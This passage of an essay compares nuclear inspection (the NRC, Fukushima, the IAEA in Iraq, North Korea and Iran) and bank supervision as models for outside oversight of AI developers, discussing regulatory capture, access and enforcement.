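The political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) explained in *Hostages of Each Other* how INPO, a private body that could not fine anyone, came to have so much influence. Once a year its president told the chief executives, in front of one another, how their plants had done. They all believed an accident at one plant could close the rest, so executives with good plants put pressure on those with bad ones. Rees also stressed that INPO was backed by the NRC's power. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on shift. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left.

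INPO's confidential reviewers saw the trouble at Peach Bottom early, but the utility changed its management only after the NRC, the public regulator, closed the plant. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the industry's wider improvement, because the NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years. INPO's teams were also visiting Davis-Besse while the reactor lid corroded.

INPO worked partly because a disaster at one utility could bring restrictions on all of them, and AI developers face a similar risk. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies and lost little by showing each other their weaknesses. There is also no American regulator that can order an AI developer to halt operations for safety reasons, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

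### Japan before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan had resident inspectors too, but they worked for the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

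The commission had better evidence than most people who allege capture. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could black out the plant, and that NISA knew TEPCO had done nothing about the risk but gave it no specific instructions. A second regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. NISA also depended on TEPCO for information. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO did not give NISA that figure until four days before the disaster.

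Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, told government officials in 2000 that TEPCO had concealed cracks in a reactor. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the officials passed his name to the company. A regulator that exposes its informants will soon lose tips like those relied on by the coal-mine inspectors Ayres and Braithwaite describe.

In the English edition of the commission's report, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, replied in the Financial Times that blaming culture excused the individuals who had made the decisions. The Onagawa plant also complicates the commission's account. It had the same regulator and stood closer to the earthquake, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down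 safely. The weak regulator had left each company to set its own margin of safety, and Onagawa's owner chose a larger one.

Japan's Supreme Court cast doubt on whether a tougher regulator would have prevented the disaster. In 2022 it ruled three to one that the state did not owe damages, because a seawall built to the forecasts would probably not have stopped the much larger wave that came. The dissenting judge thought that NISA should also have required watertight buildings. The commission argues convincingly that regulators served the industry, but its claim that this caused the meltdowns depends on what a better regulator would have ordered.

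Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created a regulator outside the industry ministry. In 2020 it adopted an inspection system modelled on the NRC's.

### The NRC since 2025

The American model itself began to change in June 2025, when President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. No president had fired a commissioner since the agency's creation in 1975, according to the news site NOTUS. Hanson said he was fired "without cause", and a White House spokeswoman said that organisations do better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). By February 2026 the White House was reviewing all of the NRC's draft rules, the Energy Department had taken over some of the agency's authority and the president had replaced its chair, according to Camacho's *How the NRC lost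 its independence* (2026).

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss the heads of such commissions without cause. Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy*). The NRC is under pressure from a president who wants more reactors built, and limits on resident inspectors' social lives do not reduce that pressure.

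The NRC also reduced its inspections. Changes it approved in March 2026, together with others from 2025 and a separate cut to security inspections, lowered routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A typical site with two reactors previously received 2,012 hours a year, so about 1,250 remain. Every plant keeps its two residents, who will take over some work from the regional specialists. The specialists will visit less often and do some inspections remotely.

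Michael King (2026), the NRC's senior staff official, made the case for the cuts in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Since 2000, the yearly number of events that could have led towards core damage had fallen by about 60 per cent, and emergency reactor shutdowns had roughly halved. He also argued that some inspections used many hours and found little. These improvements are real, but they occurred under heavier inspection, so they don't show how plants will perform with less. Even Davis-Besse had only green ratings, the NRC's best, from the start of the new oversight process until workers found the cavity.

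Several of the changes affect the parts of the system that failed there. The NRC raised the threshold for recording a finding in a report, over the formal objection of at least one staff member. It also had a separate team inspect companies' programmes for finding and fixing their own faults, which had worked badly at FirstEnergy. These inspections had produced more findings than any other kind, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The Commission cut the team from four people to two and will send it every three years instead of every two. The staff had proposed an annual engineering inspection, but the Commission, at its chairman's urging, decided to hold that every three years as well.

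One of the smaller changes is a sensible form of cooperative oversight. If a company itself reports a problem of low to moderate significance, the NRC will still check the repair but will no longer count the problem against the plant's rating. This gives managers a reason to report problems, as long as inspectors can still catch those who don't.

In September 2026 a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. Morgan Lewis noted that future changes to reactor oversight will not normally need a vote of the commissioners. The NRC has yet to decide whether the next generation of reactors will have resident inspectors.

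## International nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

An American nuclear plant cannot turn away its resident inspectors, because the government that sends them also licenses the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has no such power over the countries it inspects. It works under agreements that each country signed, and its inspectors need the country's cooperation each time they enter a building.

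### Declared material and agreed inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and to accept IAEA checks under a safeguards agreement that each country signs. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, the IAEA's standard text for these agreements, covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into weapons.

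The country first declares how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how the buildings are laid out. The IAEA proposes inspectors, and the country can reject any of them. The accepted inspectors visit agreed points in the declared buildings, where they count and weigh the material, take samples, and check the seals and cameras left from the last visit.

The inspectors know fairly precisely what they are looking for. They measure nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

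The head of the IAEA reports to a board of 35 countries. An inspected country cannot edit these reports, but the standard safeguards agreement allows even summarised data on its nuclear material to be published only if both the board and the country agree. The board can declare a country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

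### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors, and the fuel was always there. In August 1990 the IAEA's head of safeguards called Iraq's cooperation "exemplary", which was true at the places his inspectors visited. But Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites Iraq had never declared.

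The safeguards agreement allowed the IAEA to ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but the agency had never used this power to look for undeclared work. It had little information to base a request on, because it relied mostly on what Iraq told it.

Even the IAEA's counts of nuclear fuel were less secure than they looked. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a single bomb from the reactor fuel the IAEA was checking. Inspectors came that November and found the fuel in place. Iraq apparently meant to extract the uranium before their next visit, but the Gulf War interrupted the work, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995.

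### The Additional Protocol

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a review of how it could detect undeclared work. It already had the power to use satellite images, ask for building designs earlier and test dust and soil for traces of nuclear material. But it needed each country to sign a further agreement before it could get wider access, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol.

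A country that accepts the Protocol has to tell the IAEA about its nuclear research, its production and export of nuclear equipment, and every stage of its fuel cycle from uranium mines to waste (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Inspectors can visit any declared location connected with that cycle at short notice. For a building on a nuclear site, they must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Inspectors still can't search the country at will. The country can shield secrets unrelated to the visit, and if the IAEA suspects something at an undeclared site, it normally has to ask for an explanation first.

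Countries are free to refuse the Protocol, but it binds them once it is in force, as it was for 141 countries by March 2023. A similar arrangement could suit AI developers, since a company that had volunteered for inspection could not then stop it when the findings became awkward. Iran shows why it matters that the commitment is binding. It signed the Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, applied it provisionally for two periods, and stopped in February 2021.

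### Surprise visits to Iraq, 1991 to 1998

The Security Council took a much more adversarial approach in Iraq itself. The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and economic sanctions would continue until it did. An IAEA team dealt with the nuclear programme, with help from a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which dealt with everything else. The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and Iraq had no say in who they were.

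The inspectors also had intelligence from governments. In June 1991 a team acting on American information caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying the huge magnets that Iraq used to enrich uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the inspectors still photographed the convoy. In September another team seized documents in Baghdad on bomb design. Iraqi forces surrounded the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

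UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. It uncovered the biological programme partly through foreign suppliers, whose records showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. In 1996 the inspectors demolished the programme's main factory.

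UNSCOM was much less successful at establishing that nothing was left. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so its accounts did not add up, and it had lied so often that the inspectors reasonably suspected it was hiding the missing weapons. American investigators concluded in 2004 that most of them had been gone since 1991. Assuming deception helps an overseer catch lies, but makes it harder to recognise when the party it oversees has started telling the truth.

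### Spying under UN cover

UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments and had no intelligence service of its own. From 1996, some inspectors carried radio scanners to listen to Iraqi security forces and learn how they hid things. The eavesdropping served the inspections, but it also gave intelligence agencies a reason to be in Iraq.

In January 1999 unnamed American officials admitted to The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that March that American intelligence services had used the teams for three years to eavesdrop on Iraq's military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Scott Ritter, who had led inspections and helped plan the original eavesdropping, said publicly that the United States had taken it over for its own purposes. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied knowingly helping anyone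 to spy. The details rest largely on anonymous sources, but American officials had little reason to invent an admission that embarrassed their own government and vindicated a complaint Iraq had been making for years.

The inspectors had already left Iraq by then. Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections in August 1998 and with UNSCOM altogether at the end of October. In November, under threat of attack, it agreed to cooperate again. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. He withdrew them the next day on American advice, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

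### The second set of inspectors

In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA when it missed Iraq's bomb programme, led the new commission. Its inspectors were UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

Iraq admitted the inspectors in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade, and usually gave them prompt access to sites. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and had destroyed about 70 of those missiles by the time inspections stopped. The IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents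 describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

The inspectors were right about what they had seen, and they reported it publicly to the people with the power to act. Blix was careful never to tell the Council that Iraq had no banned weapons, because old questions about anthrax and nerve gas remained open, and he asked for a few more months to inspect. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March and afterwards found no stockpiles.

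UNMOVIC resembled the regulator that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, one that is courteous but has a severe sanction in reserve. But the American government controlled the sanction, which was invasion, and used it before the inspectors had finished.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had about 90 grams. To check this, the inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant with cloths, took samples of plutonium and waste, and sent them all to laboratories abroad for chemical analysis.

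Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium already there, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium in the first year, and about 13 per cent within three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, every sample should have given the same date. Instead, the samples indicated at least three separations between 1989 and 1991, and the waste did not match the plutonium. North Korea had evidently made more than it declared, though the IAEA could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

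Waste from the earlier work could have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden some, and in February 1993 Blix, still head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both. The board supported him, but North Korea said the sites were military and refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The board referred the matter to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

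North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. The agreement put off the special inspection for years. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

The inspectors did excellent detective work with very little access. It led to the freeze, which kept North Korea from separating more plutonium for eight years. But North Korea never let the IAEA into the two waste sites, and it still received oil.

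### Iran in 2025 and 2026

When Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, almost three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA lost access to the workshops that made Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants and measure what they produced. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The full stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

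On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The dispute was over uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to see it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA has never seen the plant and does not know exactly where it is.

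The IAEA stopped work when the bombing began and by the end of June had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, and inspections of undamaged sites resumed. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day but kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites. By late February 2026 they had visited none of the bombed sites and 12 of the 13 undamaged ones. The exception was an unfinished power station with no nuclear material.

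The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. They have monitored the other sites through commercial satellite images. Early in 2026 these showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the IAEA could not tell what the vehicles were doing. By November nobody from the agency had checked that uranium for 17 months. The strikes badly damaged the plants that could have made more, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium Iran already had.

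### Who caused the loss of access?

Iran's ambassador told the IAEA board that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for the same reason (Najafi, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). He argued that international law lets a country suspend a treaty obligation when events make it impossible to perform. Iran also objected to the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes, which was part of why it suspended cooperation in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

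The United States, Britain, France and Germany blame Iran for refusing to let inspectors in. In a joint statement published by the UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they cited the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevented inspections. Like the IAEA, they said that a country could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

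Iran has a strong case for refusing visits to damaged buildings during a war. The United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the four governments' statement, which acknowledged "safety concerns" without mentioning that one of the four had done some of the bombing. Iran's case is weaker on paperwork. It has not sent the IAEA a written report on its uranium, and it did not take up an offer to review the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran. Neither would put an inspector in danger, although a truthful report would show Iran's enemies where to aim. Najafi's claim that Iran had never suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law its president signed. Some of the loss dates back to 2021, well before the bombing.

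In autumn 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran wrote to the IAEA that information on its programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has obvious reasons to say this whether or not it is worried, but given UNSCOM's history in Iraq, an inspected country could reasonably fear that its information would be misused.

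On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council will probably do nothing, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any sanctions. In November the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring the inspectors back.

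Governments that had lost patience bombed Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025. In both cases the inspectors left for their own safety, and the bombed country then kept them out, even though the inspectors had not ordered the bombing.

### How far the comparison goes

A company has far fewer ways to refuse inspection than a country does. North Korea could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, but an AI developer is bound by the law of the country where it operates. A government can require access, send officials with a warrant, and fine the company or close it. American developers can turn away government testers because Congress has not passed a law against it. The IAEA's deference to the countries it inspects is therefore a poor argument for deference to companies. The argument would be better if governments agreed to inspect each other's AI developers, since each government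 could then shield its own.

AI overseers have a harder time measuring danger than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA can report that ten bombs' worth of uranium is unaccounted for, and even Iran's allies understand what that means. Evaluators can score an AI model on a test, but nobody has agreed what score would make a model dangerous, and the score depends on the test and on how hard the evaluators tried to get the best out of the model. Removing uranium from a store also leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas someone can copy a model and leave the original in place. Inspectors could count the computer chips that models run on, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

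An AI evaluator who saw only what the developer declared, at points the developer had agreed to, would learn less than the IAEA did at Iraq's Tuwaitha site. The Additional Protocol is a more useful model because it gives inspectors wider rights to hear about research plans and to visit other buildings at short notice, and important work may never be declared.

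## Bank examiners who work inside the banks

American bank examiners have powers that international nuclear inspectors lack. By law, they can enter every bank they oversee and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can order the bank to change its conduct. Amodei had bank supervisors in mind when he proposed bringing outside evaluators into Anthropic. The examiners' record is mixed, because they have repeatedly noticed serious problems at a bank and then taken months or years to insist that the bank fix them.

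### Private ratings and private warnings

In 2015 Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, distinguished regulation from supervision (*Chair Yellen discusses Improving the Oversight of Large Financial Institutions*). Regulation is mainly the rules that firms must follow, while supervision means monitoring and examining their daily operations. The Fed shares bank supervision with the states and two other federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). At most small banks, a team arrives every 12 or 18 months to read loan files, question managers and check the figures the bank has reported. The largest banks have examiners in their offices all year.

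A full examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. The rating sums up six marks: capital, the quality of assets such as loans, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank could raise cash quickly) and sensitivity to market changes. Bankers call it CAMELS, after the initials. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and may not get permission to merge or open branches.

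Examiners who find a fault usually begin with a private written warning. If the bank does not fix the fault, they can ask its board to sign an informal agreement. As a last step, the agency can issue formal orders that stop a practice, remove senior managers or end the bank's deposit insurance. Few banks would survive losing their insurance. This sequence is close to the pyramid of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

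Supervisors keep their ratings and warnings secret, and the bank may not publish them either. One reason is that depositors who heard of a bad rating might all withdraw their money and ruin a bank that could have recovered. Supervisors also expect managers to be more candid about a weakness if it won't appear in the newspapers. But secrecy also protects weak supervisors, because until a bank fails, outsiders can't tell an agency that gets every fault fixed from one that lets faults pile up.

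### David Beim's secret report

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out what the New York Fed's supervisors had missed before the financial crisis. Beim could ask anyone anything, because the New York Fed intended to keep his report secret. A commission that Congress had set up to investigate the crisis obtained a copy and posted it online in 2011, but hardly anyone noticed until ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, wrote about it three years later.

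Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers weakened findings through layers of review until everyone could agree. Some staff thought supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference". One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, Beim (2014) told a Senate subcommittee that he had found what he called the weak form of capture at the New York Fed, in which a regulator is too timid to enforce its rules strictly. He had found no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's. He blamed the timidity partly on ambition, since examiners get ahead by agreeing with colleagues and may hope for a job at a bank.

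He also blamed the examiners' need for explanations. Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust around 1980, when his department was selling swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. The New York Fed asked to send a team to learn about them. He spent several hours explaining, and the visitors left with only an elementary understanding. The law can make a bank hand over its data, Beim said, but examiners also need its staff to tell them what the data mean, and "confrontation usually leads to delivering the facts but not more".

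So an overseer with a legal right of access still depends on the company. Beim's report relies on interviews held after a disaster, when people are looking for explanations, which weakens any study of this kind. But later events at the New York Fed fitted its findings fairly well.

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Beim had recommended hiring outspoken experts. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in banks' compliance departments, and stationed her inside Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of the recordings public in 2014.

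One dispute concerned a deal with Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to show regulators more capital. Goldman agreed to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years and then return them. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, put the fee at $40 million and called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra noticed a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed, but Silva said he had never given one. When the examiners raised it, a Goldman executive replied that the clause was there for Goldman's benefit, and the examiners moved on.

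After the meeting, one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals. Goldman was legally required to answer the Fed's questions, but examiners can't ask about a deal they don't know about. The team then discussed sending a letter that would express concern without requiring Goldman to do anything.

Some of the deference came from outside the group of examiners working at Goldman. Silva had wanted to go further, but he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel "reined me in" because the lawyer did not want the Fed to assert powers it lacked.

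Segarra lost her job over a dispute about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that the bank had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance, and the executive in charge of conflicts had told her that the bank had no definition of a conflict. Another examiner then pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's published code of conduct. In a 40-minute meeting, Silva urged Segarra to write that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and needed to improve it dramatically. She refused, though she said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her finding. Silva fired her a week later.

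The New York Fed said it had dismissed her only for poor performance, and rejected her allegations about its integrity. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts. The recordings partly support the Fed's complaints about her manner, since she interrupted people and could be brusque. Two experts who had worked as examiners told ProPublica that Goldman's code of conduct did not meet the guidance. Silva's wording was still a reasonable description of what Goldman had. His refusal to let her file her own finding and be overruled is harder to defend, because filing it would have left a record of the disagreement.

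Segarra sued in 2013 under a law that protects whistleblowers at banking agencies. The New York Fed asked the court to seal parts of her complaint because they contained confidential supervisory information. In April 2014 a judge dismissed the case. According to ProPublica, the judge ruled that the law covered an examiner who discloses information to a third party, but not one whose superiors ask her to alter it. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Segarra had also failed to connect her firing to a disclosure about a possible violation of a law or regulation. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), so no court decided why the New York Fed had fired her.

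Dudley (2014) defended his staff before the Senate subcommittee that also heard from Beim. In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, he pointed to 36 public enforcement actions since 2009 against institutions that the New York Fed supervised, with $1.2 billion in fines. That is a respectable total, but nobody outside the Fed could tell how many cases had deserved an order but ended with a private letter.

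### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California, which served technology companies and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. California's banking regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

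Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, along with more than two dozen documents it normally keeps secret. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* gives enough dates to compare what examiners knew with what they did.

| When | What examiners knew | What they did |
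|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | The bank managed interest rate risk poorly | Gave informal advice, and no formal warning until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | Its plans for raising cash had basic faults | Sent six warnings but left the liquidity rating at satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Its risk management was "not effective" | Sent three warnings, and lowered the rating in August |
| July 2022 onwards | It kept failing its own test of whether it could survive a cash shortage | Treated the shortfall as "operational", although it broke a regulation |
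| August 2022 onwards | Weaknesses were widespread | Spent over seven months preparing an informal agreement, which the bank never received |

The August 2022 downgrade was the bank's first since at least 2017. In the worked example's terms, examiners found many of the faults (a fairly high f) but rarely acted on them in time (a low r).

The examiners missed some problems. They gave the bank the top rating for liquidity until it outgrew the category for smaller firms in 2021, and they did not consider interest rates a material risk until late 2022. A new and larger team took over in 2021 but assumed from the old ratings that the bank was sound. When the team found the liquidity faults that November, some staff asked whether they could reasonably change a rating that was only four months old.

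Examiners in San Francisco also usually sought agreement from the Fed's staff in Washington before changing a rating. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, policy changes in the years before the failure had put more weight on reducing burdens on banks and had raised the burden of proof on supervisors. Proof that a bank is in danger often comes too late to be useful. The NRC's staff had made a similar mistake at Davis-Besse by refusing to act without absolute proof.

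The Fed already knew all of this. Its inspector general had studied 35 banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 and found that many examiners had spotted the main risks but had not made managers deal with them in time. The Fed itself noted the resemblance to Beim's findings and said that neither his report nor an internal one from 2010 had been formally completed.

Michael Barr, who led the 2023 review, had taken charge of supervision in July 2022, so he had a reason to blame his predecessors' policies. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objected that the review blamed a 2018 law that eased the rules for medium-sized banks, rather than inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. Higher rates did damage the bank, but part of an examiner's job is to check whether banks can withstand them.

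### Two examiners, one bank

These cases cannot show what a tougher examiner would have done at the same bank. Comparing strict agencies with lenient ones would not show it either, because banks can choose their regulators by changing their charter type. A 1994 law meant to spare healthy state-chartered banks from two examinations a year accidentally created a better comparison. It led federal and state examiners to take turns on a fixed schedule. They used the same rules and rating scale, and a bank could not choose whose turn it was.

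*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare each bank's ratings under the two kinds of examiner between 1996 and 2010, and found that federal examiners were clearly stricter.

| Downgrades | By federal examiners | By state examiners | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks the Fed examined in turn with a state | 73% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Banks the FDIC examined in turn with a state | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
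| All banks | 62% | 38% | 1.6 |
| All banks, downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |

Most examinations did not change the rating, so the gap is smaller than these shares might suggest. On average, a downgrade was about 7 percentage points more likely than an upgrade at the first federal examination, and an upgrade was about 5 points more likely than a downgrade at the following state examination. During federal turns, banks also held more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit, but their lending grew just as fast.

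Agarwal and colleagues thought it unlikely that the two kinds of examiner complemented each other, with the lenient state examiners learning things that the strict federal ones could use, as a defender of cooperation might hope. State examiners tended to reverse federal downgrades, and they were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need a thorough examination. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, though a comparison between states is weaker evidence than a comparison within one bank.

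The study traced the leniency mainly to concern for local jobs and to a shortage of money and skilled staff. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs in banking. The banks it covered were small, with average assets of roughly $100 million to $160 million in 1996, and examiners visited them rather than working there permanently. The study is good evidence that an overseer's sympathies affect its judgments, but it did not test whether working inside a company creates those sympathies.

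Three economists at the New York Fed, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, studied whether closer attention from examiners makes banks safer. Each of the Fed's 12 regional banks spends extra hours on the largest banks in its own district, so a bank that gets a lot of attention in one district might get much less in a district with larger banks. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), they matched the top-ranked banks in each district with similar banks that ranked lower elsewhere. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. Matching cannot rule out every other difference between the banks, but the result suggests that supervision has an effect. The study did not compare friendly examiners with hostile ones.

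### Why a job at a bank need not mean capture

Silva left the New York Fed in 2013 for GE Capital, a large lender. Beim asked how Silva could have decided how tough to be without the possibility of such a job in the back of his mind. The career data do not support this suspicion well, though it is natural.

*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes two views of regulators' moves to bank jobs. One is that the prospect of a bank job distorts regulators' decisions in the banks' favour, and the other is that it helps agencies attract skilled people. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, more should leave for banks when enforcement is lax, whereas if banks want people who understand the rules, more should leave when enforcement is strict.

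In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tested these predictions using the CVs of more than 35,000 current and former regulators on a professional networking site. In periods of intense enforcement, more people joined and left the agencies, though departures rose much less. This fits the second explanation, which the economists called "regulatory schooling", better than a trade of favours.

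These data track moves between jobs, so they can't show how any individual examiner treated a future employer. People who post their CVs online may also be unusually interested in changing jobs. Regulatory schooling has a drawback too, because an examiner whose market value depends on knowing complicated rules has a reason to like them. And the hope of moving to a bank can influence an examiner who never does, as Makkai and Braithwaite's nursing home inspectors showed.

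### Rotation, waiting periods and a second opinion

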